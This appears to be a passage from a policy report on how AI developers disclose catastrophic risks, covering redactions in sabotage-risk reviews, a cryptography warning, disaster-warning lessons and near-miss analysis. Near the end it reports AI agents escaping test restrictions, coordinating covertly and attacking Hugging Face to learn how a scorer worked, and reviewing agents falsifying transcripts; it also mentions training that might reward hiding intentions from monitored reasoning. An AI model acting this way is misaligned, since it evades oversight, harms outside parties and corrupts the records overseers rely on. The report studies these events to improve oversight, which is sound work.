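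The decision about whether a report's redactions are minor belongs to Anthropic's chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. The chief executive and the responsible officer also approve the report, so they have an interest in finding that its redactions are minor. Employees who have read the full version can object, and the trust can request a review at any time. Even so, a heavily redacted report on a less capable model might never get a review.

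### What reviewers found behind the redactions

METR had tested this approach on Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, with access to both the redacted and full versions. METR found that the redactions were fairly small and covered Anthropic's data filtering, its training methods, differences between model generations, and the progress of its internal research. Anthropic marked each redaction in the text and said it made them to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that these reasons applied and judged the redactions justified on balance.

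The only redactions material to METR's assessment concerned how much the newer models differed from earlier ones. METR asked Anthropic to summarise these redactions, and Anthropic added some details to the public version.

METR may have learned more by asking questions than by reading the hidden passages. It gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not rewarded the model for keeping bad intentions out of its written reasoning. Anthropic first replied that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report. METR could not publish the company's answers, and Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication, although Anthropic made no changes.

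METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined five redactions in a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had attributed four to intellectual property, but METR found that one of those passages contained only commercially sensitive information. The fifth redaction, labelled "public safety", also protected the company's security. METR thought all five were reasonable but that Anthropic could publish part of one passage. These corrections are minor, but most readers can't see the redacted text and have to rely on the labels.

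A bigger problem was information that had never been in the report. Anthropic told METR privately that its test of covert sabotage had methodological flaws and that the model had probably done worse than the published score. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability and slightly more worried that other tests had undetected flaws. Readers of the public version saw no redaction mark where this information was missing. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included such information, and rules about redaction don't cover facts that a developer leaves out of the first draft. Reviewers should therefore also say which private answers changed their minds, as METR did for several issues here.

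METR agreed that the four companies in its 2026 report could redact or anonymise information about themselves, but they had no right to approve the final publication. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw without public notice before it approved the use of its information, so one with bad results could have left without readers knowing. METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies affected which redactions it challenged. Reviewers with other sources of access and money would find it easier to object to redactions.

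### The cryptography warning of December 2026

While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects online data. The discovery could affect most of the internet, and the companies had to decide what to publish about it. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

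By then the public had received several confusing warnings. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the week unfolded. On Monday, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency (NSA) cited separate, private discoveries by AI companies and called for a faster move to post-quantum encryption. The same day, American agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Someone who read only the headlines could easily have thought the government was recommending the standards an AI had just broken.

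Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes an "information vacuum" that people filled with speculation, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks.

In the joint statement, the companies said that the private discoveries were unrelated to Monday's, did not affect the newer US standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They urged everyone to adopt those standards and moved up their own switch, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

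Readers could act on the main recommendation. A company could plan its own move to the new standards and stop buying equipment that doesn't support them. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. The developers' own deadline also helped, because other organisations could compare their plans with it.

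But an organization with hundreds of systems could not tell which to fix first, because it didn't know which algorithms were affected, whether they were slightly weaker or completely broken, or how soon someone might be able to read messages it had already sent. "Not an immediate threat" is as vague as a rating of "low". The companies could have given a range for when they expected a practical attack, or admitted that they had no basis for an estimate.

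Withholding the names of the affected algorithms may have achieved little. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who concluded after the NSA's advisory that a widely used group of 256-bit elliptic-curve systems was probably broken or much weaker than previously thought. He may be wrong, but a foreign intelligence agency could reason the same way, while a hospital's IT manager probably could not. When experts can work out a secret from the official advice, withholding it mostly hurts less expert defenders. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, told those defenders simply to assume that anything using elliptic curves or RSA, another common system, was affected.

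The case for withholding the methods was much stronger. A software update can't repair a mathematical weakness in an algorithm, so every affected system has to switch to a different algorithm, and attackers could use a published method in the meantime. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two other attacks in detail, but neither affected any system in use.

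The safety argument for withholding the dates is weaker. Precise dates might show rivals how quickly the models were improving, but without at least approximate dates, outsiders can't check whether the companies reported the weaknesses promptly.

The companies might also have been able to offer some proof without revealing a method. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, explains that a complete attack is easy to verify, because other people can run the code and see whether it recovers secret keys. A developer that didn't want to share its code could recover a key that someone else had chosen. Anyone could check the answer without learning how the developer found it, although they would learn which system was weak. This wouldn't work for an attack that is only somewhat faster than earlier ones. Such an attack may need a machine-checked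 proof, and experts would still have to confirm that it proves the right thing.

### What securities law encourages

Investors are another audience. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic both hoped to go public soon. Companies that go public in the United States must describe the main risks to their business, and investors can sue if the description misleads them.

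Investors may have a case against a company that describes a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network Google+ had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that there had been no material changes to its risk factors. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California let investors sue over those reports, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle.

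The same court ruled against Facebook in 2023. The company had warned that others could misuse its users' data, although it allegedly knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica already had. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. Both rulings allowed investors to pursue their claims without establishing that the company had committed fraud.

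This should make AI developers more open about incidents. For example, Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during tests, so the same objection would apply if the company warned investors that its models "could" one day do this.

The law does less to encourage precision. A lawyer can deal with the Facebook problem by writing that incidents "have occurred and may occur again", and a broad warning makes it harder for investors to complain later that they weren't warned. Securities regulators discourage generic warnings, but companies seldom get into trouble for warning too much. The warning of existential risk in Anthropic's prospectus, for example, protects the company well because it covers almost any disaster its models could cause.

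Investors and the public also need to know different things. Suppose the developer in the invented grid example is worth $500 billion and would become worthless if the attack happened. At a yearly likelihood of 15 in 10,000, shareholders would expect to lose $750 million a year, or 0.15% of the company's value, and share prices often move by more than that in a day. People in the blackout could die, while shareholders can lose only what they invested. A prospectus could therefore include enough information for investors but too little for everyone else.

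### Sorting the grid disclosure

A developer can apply all this by dividing its draft into separate facts, figures and methods, and taking each item through these steps:

1. Identify who needs the item, and whether they need it to check a claim or to protect themselves.
2. Estimate whether publication would make the harm more likely, given what attackers already know or could infer from the rest of the disclosure. If it would not, publish the item unless it is a real trade secret or the law forbids publication.
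3. If the item can't be public, publish a less specific version that still supports the conclusion.
4. Show the full item to outside reviewers. If a leak would be too dangerous, or the law restricts access, give it only to the government.
5. Mark the gap, and state the reason, who has seen the item and when the developer will reconsider.

Embarrassment and fear of lawsuits are not reasons to withhold anything at any step. The next table applies the procedure to the grid example, using only invented items.

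| Item | Who sees it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario, its likelihood and the four stage probabilities | Public | Hospitals and electricity companies need them, and they describe no method |
| How often testers tried to defeat the filters, and how often they succeeded | Public | Readers can compare the results with the estimate of 0.1 |
| The requests that got past the filters | Reviewers | Attackers could copy them |
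| How the second route works | Reviewers | Publication could make the attack four times as likely; the public learns only that the route exists |
| How the developer trained its filter | Reviewers | Trade secret |
| A three-week failure of the monitoring system, since repaired | Public | Embarrassing, but no longer useful to attackers |
| An unrepaired flaw in a type of grid equipment | Government | Attackers could use it against many grids |
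| Police intelligence about particular criminal groups | Government | Publication could warn the groups |

Timing affects several of these choices. While the monitoring system was still broken, the developer should have told only reviewers and the government. Once it closes the second route, it can probably publish how the route worked. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing details. AI developers could set a similar date for each withheld item, with extensions for flaws that take longer to fix. The electricity company needs to know about the flaw in its equipment before that date, so the developer should ask the government to confirm that it has warned the company.

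The reviewers can then tell the public how much the missing items matter. An invented statement might read:

> We saw every withheld item except the two that went only to the government. None of those we saw would move the yearly likelihood outside the published range of 6 to 105 in 10,000. We think the developer could reveal more about how it trained its filter. We can't judge whether the flaw in the grid equipment makes a successful intrusion more likely than the developer estimates.

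The last sentence identifies the part of the estimate that only the government can check. An official who has seen the flaw could publicly confirm that the developer's figure of 0.1 for a successful intrusion is reasonable, or ask for a higher one, without describing the equipment.

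## Connecting the disclosure to warning signs and emergency plans

A hospital manager who reads that the grid attack has a 15 in 10,000 chance each year knows roughly how likely it is, but not how to prepare for it or what should make them more worried. Disaster researchers have found that people are much more likely to act on a warning that covers these practical points.

### What makes people act on a warning

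*Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990) reviewed more than 200 studies and found that the content and style of a warning strongly affect whether people heed it. A good warning describes the hazard, the place, the time available, what people should do, and who is giving the advice. It is also specific, consistent, certain, clear and accurate. "Get to high ground" is too vague because people differ on what counts as high, so "ground higher than the top of City Hall" is better.

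Officials can give definite advice even if they are unsure about the hazard. In Mileti and Sorensen's example of a bomb threat, officials admit they don't know whether there is a bomb but tell everyone to leave the building. An AI developer with low confidence in its estimate could be equally direct about what an electricity company should do.

People seldom act on the first warning they receive. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) describes how they first check with family, neighbours and other sources, whatever the hazard. It therefore helps if several sources give the same advice. A hospital would probably take a warning about the grid more seriously if it came from the developer, the electricity company and a government agency together rather than from the developer alone.

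Officials often hold back warnings because they fear causing panic or raising a false alarm. Mileti and Sorensen found that panic is very rare, and that people tolerate false alarms if officials explain them. About 70% of hurricane evacuation warnings were false alarms, yet people were still willing to leave. Frequent, unexplained false alarms do more damage, especially if the response is expensive.

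Most of this research concerns dangers that are hours or days away, while a risk report usually covers months or years. A developer can use a risk report to arrange how a later warning would work, but not as the warning itself. Mileti and Sorensen recommend that the people who detect a hazard and the people who manage emergencies agree beforehand on when to share information, and that they set up a backup line of communication.

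### The reassurance at L'Aquila

In January 2009, small earthquakes became more frequent around the Italian city of L'Aquila. Gioacchino Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, began predicting larger ones from radon gas measurements. Some people left their towns because of his predictions, at least two of which were false alarms. Government scientists replied, correctly, that nobody had a valid method for predicting earthquakes and that a large one was still improbable.

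On 31 March, Italy's civil protection department convened its expert commission on major risks in L'Aquila. *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, 2013) quotes a wiretap in which the department's head, Guido Bertolaso, had called the meeting "more of a media operation" to reassure the public. Before it began, his deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told the press that according to scientists there was "no danger" because the tremors were releasing energy. This was wrong. The experts concluded only that a series of small earthquakes was not a sure sign of a large one. *The L'Aquila Quake Decision and the Stigma Against Science* (Joffe, 2013) points out that "unlikely but cannot be ruled out" had reached the public as "no danger".

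Shortly before 11 p.m. on 5 April, a stronger tremor shook the city. People in that part of Italy traditionally spent the night outdoors after such a shock. Vincenzo Vittorini discussed doing so with his wife and nine-year-old daughter, but he remembered the official reassurances and persuaded them to stay inside. A few hours later a magnitude 6.3 earthquake brought down their building, and his wife and daughter were among the 309 people it killed.

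In October 2012 a court convicted six scientists and De Bernardinis, who had told the public there was no danger, of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. According to Science Chronicle (2016), the trial judge, Marco Billi, blamed them for failing to analyse the risk properly and rejected the view of many scientists abroad that Italy was punishing them for failing to predict an earthquake. In November 2014 an appeal court cleared the six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, which it suspended (Mackinnon, 2014). Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* (2014) reports that the court acquitted him over 16 deaths but not over 13 others. Italy's highest court upheld these outcomes a year later, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

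Jordan, who chaired an international commission on earthquake forecasting after the disaster, saw no merit in the prosecutions but thought the officials had made a serious mistake. A week before the earthquake, the tremors had made a large one perhaps 100 times more likely. The chance was still low, and an alarm would have been more than 100 times as likely to prove false as silence was to miss a large earthquake. The authorities stressed that the chance was low and said little about how much it had risen. Many people took this as what Jordan calls an "anti-alarm", a promise that no large earthquake would come.

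Evacuating the whole city would have been hard to justify at such a low probability. But sleeping outdoors after a strong tremor meant only an uncomfortable night for a family, and the reassurance persuaded some people to give up that precaution. Californian experts handled a similar case better a week before the L'Aquila meeting. After a series of small earthquakes near the San Andreas Fault, they put the chance of a larger one in the following days at 1% to 5% and alerted the authorities, according to Physics World's *How to forecast an earthquake*. No large earthquake followed.

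An AI developer's rating of a risk as "low" could also lead a hospital to postpone a generator test. To avoid this, the developer should say how much the risk has changed as well as how large it is. "Ten times higher than last year, but still below 1 in 500" gives the hospital a reason to check its generators without suggesting that a blackout is likely.

### The tsunami estimates at Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had estimates of the tsunami risk at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant years before the disaster, but it did not act on them or disclose them promptly. In 2008 it calculated that a magnitude 8.3 offshore earthquake could cause tsunamis of 8.4 to 15.7 metres. The plant was prepared for at most 5.7 metres, according to Japan Press Weekly (2011). TEPCO decided the calculation needed checking and did not submit the results to the regulator until 7 March 2011.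 The head of the regulator's earthquake-safety section told The Hindu that he first saw the estimates that day and said the company must respond quickly if they were right. Four days later, a tsunami of roughly 15 metres disabled nearly all the plant's power supplies, and three reactors melted down.

TEPCO argued that the calculation was only a trial and lacked a reasonable model of where the wave would begin (Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*). In March 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives (CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*). In June the Tokyo High Court overturned an order for former executives to pay 13 trillion yen, about $90 billion, and ruled that the tsunami had not been foreseeable (JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster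 compensation ruling*). The Carnegie Endowment (2012), however, had concluded that the accident was preventable, partly because TEPCO and the regulator paid too little attention to evidence that large tsunamis had flooded the region about once every thousand years.

A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 comes to about 4% over a plant's forty-year life, and is ten times the American benchmark for severe core damage. The 2008 calculation may have been too uncertain to justify an enormous sea wall, but it was a good enough reason to tell the regulator and protect the backup power supply. An AI developer with an alarming but preliminary test result faces a similar choice. It should set a deadline for checking such results, and report any that it hasn't ruled out by then.

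The emergency plans failed too. The *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) by the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations describes an emergency centre about 5 kilometres from the plant that staff had to abandon. The earthquake had cut its power and communications, and the building had no filters to keep out radioactive material. Planners had not considered that an earthquake and a nuclear accident could happen together. An AI developer could make the same mistake by planning to use telephones and computers to warn hospitals about a blackout that would disable those devices.

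### Why good preparation can look like a waste

If people heed a warning and prevent a disaster, the warning may look mistaken, which is often called the preparedness paradox. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that might have misread the new date. Few serious failures followed, and many people decided that the danger had been exaggerated. Countries that did much less also had few failures, which gives that view some support, but the repairs may still have prevented many failures.

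One year without a disaster can't show whether preparations worked, because even a disaster with a 1 in 20 chance each year doesn't happen in 95% of years. The paradox can also keep useless precautions in place, because anyone can claim credit for a disaster that didn't happen. Planners should therefore decide in advance what the preparations are meant to improve, such as the share of hospitals whose generators can run for a week, and then measure it.

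### What AI frameworks offer emergency planners

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework summarises the company's incident response plan. Staff may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, colleagues, users, regulators or the press. They then judge how severe it is, investigate the cause, contain the harm and work out whether the law requires a report. These steps are sensible, but the published summary doesn't give the severity levels, name any outside emergency contacts or advise people who might be harmed. Apart from legally required reports, OpenAI promises only to consider whether to contact anyone else.

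OpenAI uses its risk tiers for cyberattacks mainly to make its own decisions about safeguards and releases, but the tiers could be more useful to emergency planners. A model reaches the highest tier if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. An electricity company that knew a model had reached this tier could make repairs sooner or disconnect vulnerable equipment.

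The reporting laws set short deadlines, such as 24 hours in California for an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and two days under the EU's code for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But these reports go to government after something has gone wrong, so they may be too late to help an electricity company prepare.

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers have clear internal triggers for stronger safeguards but have not planned with others for what happens if prevention fails. He proposes a registry in which a public authority publishes scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps between the plans.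 For example, a developer might expect the grid operator to disconnect its equipment during an attack, while the operator expects the developer to cut off the attackers first.

Companies may resist written triggers because they limit the freedom to decide later. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with access to public computing resources, and making companies forfeit a bond if they fail to act when a trigger is met. Nobody has shown that these incentives would work for AI, but a small trial covering one scenario and one industry would take few resources.

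Other proposals concern what governments should do. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith et al., 2024) examines how the US government would cope with a loss of control over an AI system, the theft of a powerful model, and a biological weapon made with AI. It notes that the National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risks, and recommends agreed triggers for emergency plans, regular drills, and a hotline with staff who could recognise an AI emergency. In the loss-of-control scenario, it calls for the government to halt development of the system, secure the model and bring experts together within 48 hours, which would be difficult if officials had not already settled who was in charge.

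China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends that regulators also require developers to have safety frameworks. These would fit prevention and monitoring, the first two of the four phases in China's emergency law, but would add less to response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues say they are more interested in prevention than in response, but a hospital that has already lost power needs a response plan.

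Developers could practise their part in existing exercises. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, has run a simulated attack called GridEx every two years since 2011, most recently in November 2025. A developer could join the next one to test whether its warnings reach grid operators and whether those operators know how to respond.

### Who should do the planning

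Some people would object that an AI developer can't plan for society because it doesn't know how to run a hospital, has no authority over the electricity grid, and has no democratic mandate to decide what a city should do in an emergency. These are good reasons not to let developers choose the response.

Developers hold evidence that nobody else has. Wasil and colleagues point out that developers' researchers are often among the first to notice dangerous capabilities and early signs of risk. An electricity company, for example, can't count the suspicious users a developer has blocked. The developer should therefore supply the evidence and propose thresholds, while grid operators, hospitals and public officials decide what to do when a threshold is crossed. Jordan similarly recommends that scientists estimate the hazard and officials weigh the downsides of acting on it.

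### Two warning signs for the grid

In the invented grid example, the developer could agree on two warning signs with the electricity company and the government. All the details in this table are invented.

| Warning sign | Threshold | Who receives the warning | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer blocks accounts for suspicious questions about grid control equipment | 6 or more in a month, compared with an average of 2 | The national cybersecurity agency, grid operators and hospitals, within 24 hours | Operators turn off unnecessary remote access and search their logs for intruders; hospitals test generators and top up fuel |
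| Outside testers get past the developer's filters and monitoring | 5 or more of 20 monthly attempts, compared with an expected 2 | The AI regulator, the cybersecurity agency and grid operators, within 24 hours | The regulator checks that the developer has restricted requests about grid equipment until it repairs its safeguards; operators increase their own monitoring |

Most of the blocked accounts probably belong to students, hobbyists and security researchers rather than attackers. If blocks occur independently at an average of two a month, an alarm threshold of six in a month would cause a false alarm about once every five years, and a threshold of four would cause one nearly twice a year. If the average rose to six a month, the number of blocks would reach the threshold of four in the first month 85% of the time, compared with 55% for the threshold of six. Grid operators should help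 choose the threshold, since they would have to deal with the false alarms.

The cost of the response matters just as much. A yearly chance of 15 in 10,000 is about 1 in 35,000 a week. If being fully prepared for the blackout would prevent $20 million of harm at a hospital, an extra week of preparation would be worth only about $580. If the first warning sign made an attack ten times more likely that week, preparation would be worth about $5,800. That might pay for a generator test and some fuel, but it would not justify cancelling every operation.

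The warning itself should follow the rules that Mileti and Sorensen describe. An invented example might read:

> The developer and the national cybersecurity agency have agreed on this warning. The developer has blocked seven accounts this month for suspicious questions about grid control equipment, compared with the usual two. We don't know whether anyone is planning an attack. Grid operators in the region should turn off unnecessary remote access by 6 p.m. today and check their logs for the past 30 days. Hospitals should test their generators and top up fuel by Friday. We will send an update on Friday, even if nothing has changed.

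The developer should arrange a backup, such as satellite phones, in case the blackout begins before everyone has received the message. It can tell the public what the warning signs are, but should give the exact thresholds only to reviewers and the organisations that will receive the warnings. Otherwise criminals could spread their questions over several months to stay below the thresholds.

A group that used a stolen copy of the model, or another company's model, might trigger neither sign. A developer that reports no warning signs should therefore explain which attacks it could not detect, so that hospitals don't take the report as a guarantee that they will have power.

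## Revising the disclosure after incidents and near misses

If either warning sign appeared, hospitals would test their generators, and the developer should also check whether its estimate of 15 in 10,000 was still right. It should do the same after a near miss, an event that could have led to catastrophe but did not. Near misses are the best evidence available on catastrophes that have never happened, because they occur more often and can show which safeguards failed. On the developer's figures in the invented grid example, a criminal group would get past the filters and monitoring about once in 50 years, while a blackout would happen about once in 2,000 years. If two groups got past them in the first three years, the developer would have good reason to doubt its figures, even if no blackout had occurred.

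### How close each event came

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has ranked near misses at American reactors since 1979. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up its precursor programme shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, on the advice of Harold Lewis's review group. A precursor is an event that would probably have led to severe core damage if other things had also failed.

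Staff rank these events by the chance of core damage given what had already gone wrong, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*. They treat the failures that occurred as certain and give other possible failures their usual probabilities. Suppose a plant loses outside power and one of its two backup generators doesn't start. If the other generator fails 1 time in 50, and a total loss of power damages the core 1 time in 10, the event had a 1 in 500 chance of damaging the core.

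The NRC counts an event as a precursor if this chance was at least 1 in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it was at least 1 in 1,000. Under its screening rules, staff dismiss minor events, such as the failure of one component that had a working backup. American plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. Staff dismissed 141 and analysed the other 24 (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

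An AI developer could rank near misses the same way, using the stages of its own estimate, as this table shows for the invented grid example.

| What happened | What else would have had to happen | Chance of the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's filters block a criminal group | The group defeats the filters and monitoring, breaks into the grid and causes severe harm | 1 in 400 |
| A group gets past the filters and monitoring but can't break into the grid | It breaks in and causes severe harm | 1 in 40 |
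| A group breaks into the grid, but the operator restores power within hours | The harm passes the severity line | 1 in 4 |

Nobody is hurt in any of these cases, but all three would be "significant" by the nuclear standard.

The NRC also scores periods when a safeguard wasn't working, by estimating how much the chance of core damage rose during them. Suppose the developer's monitoring fails for three weeks, and a criminal group's chance of defeating the safeguards rises from 0.1 to 0.5. If attempts are equally likely at any time of year, the failure adds about 1 in 8,700 to the risk of a blackout. This figure gives readers a much better idea of how serious the lapse was than a statement that the developer has "no evidence of harm".

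These scores are only as reliable as the analysis behind them. If a near miss follows a route the developer never considered, the calculation may make it look harmless. The developer should treat such an event as evidence that the analysis is incomplete.

### The flights before Challenger

People can also take a near miss as proof of safety. In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold and let hot gas escape from a booster rocket. Gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights, but those shuttles came home safely, and NASA kept flying.

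The physicist Richard Feynman criticised this reasoning in an appendix to the official report on the accident. On one earlier flight, gas had burned a third of the way through a seal. Officials said this left a safety factor of three, because the seal would fail only if gas burned all the way through. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected the seals to burn at all, so any burning showed that NASA didn't understand what was happening. He compared the successful flights to surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

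Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one. It lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, so the engineers were roughly right and the managers' figure was too low by a factor of more than 1,000.

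Engineers had argued against the Challenger launch the night before, but they had trouble proving that cold was the problem. The discussion focused on flights with damaged seals, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. Investigators later included the flights without damage and found that gas had damaged seals on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above, but on all four colder flights. AI developers should therefore publish how many tests went normally, and under what conditions, alongside those that went wrong.

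### Updating the grid estimate

Suppose that in the invented grid example a criminal group gets past the developer's filters and monitoring but fails to break into the grid. The developer's own figures put the chance of this at only 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 1.8% a year, though someone reasoning like NASA's managers might conclude from the failed attack that the grid is secure. Suppose also that the chance would be ten times as high, at 18%, if the developer's reasoning was wrong.

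Before the near miss, the developer thought there was a 5% chance that its reasoning was wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the new chance:

(0.05 × 0.18) / (0.05 × 0.18 + 0.95 × 0.018) = 0.34

The yearly likelihood of the blackout then becomes:

0.66 × 0.0005 + 0.34 × 0.02 = 0.0071

Without rounding, the result is about 0.0072, or 1 in 140. That is nearly five times the earlier estimate of 1 in 680 and 36 times a tolerance of 1 in 5,000, even though nobody lost power.

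The result depends on how much likelier the near miss would be if the reasoning was wrong.

| How many times likelier | Chance that the reasoning is wrong | Yearly likelihood of the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1 in 680 |
| 3 | 14% | 1 in 320 |
| 10 | 34% | 1 in 140 |
| 30 | 61% | 1 in 80 |

No one can measure this factor, so the developer should choose it before an incident or near miss occurs. After a near miss, staff with a product to launch will be tempted to say they had expected something like it.

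A year without a near miss is much weaker evidence. It would lower the chance of faulty reasoning from 5% to only 4.2%, and the yearly likelihood from 1 in 680 to about 1 in 760. Even that small reduction is justified only if the developer would have noticed a near miss.

The developer would presumably repair the flaw that the group used, but that alone wouldn't justify returning to the estimate of 1 in 680. The repair blocks only one method of attack, and the near miss suggests that the developer misunderstands how attackers behave. To lower the estimate, the developer would need to explain why its safeguards failed and show, preferably through outside testers, that similar attacks no longer work.

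### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The most serious publicly known near miss of 2026 involved OpenAI's AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full ability, but they were not supposed to have access to the internet or to one another. They got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

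METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The harm was far below any severity threshold, but a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one of the kinds of conduct listed in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

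OpenAI had several chances to stop it. This timeline comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | Staff investigate an alert and trace it to a test, but decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the affected system offline |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
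| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates an alert and realises that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

The events of May and June were precursors. Scoring them would have meant asking what still prevented an attack on an outside company, and there was little. OpenAI uses automated monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but they did not run on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI knew its agents were involved, according to KQED. A company with weaker defences might not have stopped it.

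The explanation of the agents' motive changed as well. OpenAI (2026) first reported that the agents had wanted to steal the test's answers. METR found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already worked out the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got them. Guarding the answers more closely would not have removed the motive METR found.

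METR's investigation also had limits. OpenAI chose which dates it covered, and it did not cover the events of May or OpenAI's handling of the incident, which matter most to whether OpenAI should have revised its view of the risk earlier. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR said it had noted any important redactions. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and these agents often made mistakes. In about 7% of the transcripts METR assessed, the agents had falsified parts of the record on a small scale.

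OpenAI's published Preparedness Framework had described parts of such an event. Its highest tier covers cyberattacks carried out without human help, and it includes the undermining of safeguards as a research category. But it has no scenario in which agents escape from a safety test together and attack another company. Such a scenario would have given a developer a reason to monitor its tests at least as closely as its products.

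Afterwards OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", paused part of its training and required monitoring for many more tests. Staff must now pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. These changes are substantial, but in its account OpenAI doesn't say how much the incident raised its estimate of the risk, or how much the new safeguards lowered it.

OpenAI's agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in a later experiment that used ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This is good evidence that a similar incident is less likely in ChatGPT, but it is less reassuring about work inside the company, where the most capable models run first and, in this case, ran with fewer protections.

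### Whether the attack was foreseeable

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack and other incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI ignored obvious signs that agents had escaped in the preceding weeks. The state is suing under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and wants a court to order changes and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation.

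Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company also pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation and its stronger safeguards. The first point may not help OpenAI much, because it is hard to call a problem unforeseeable when every lab has identified it.

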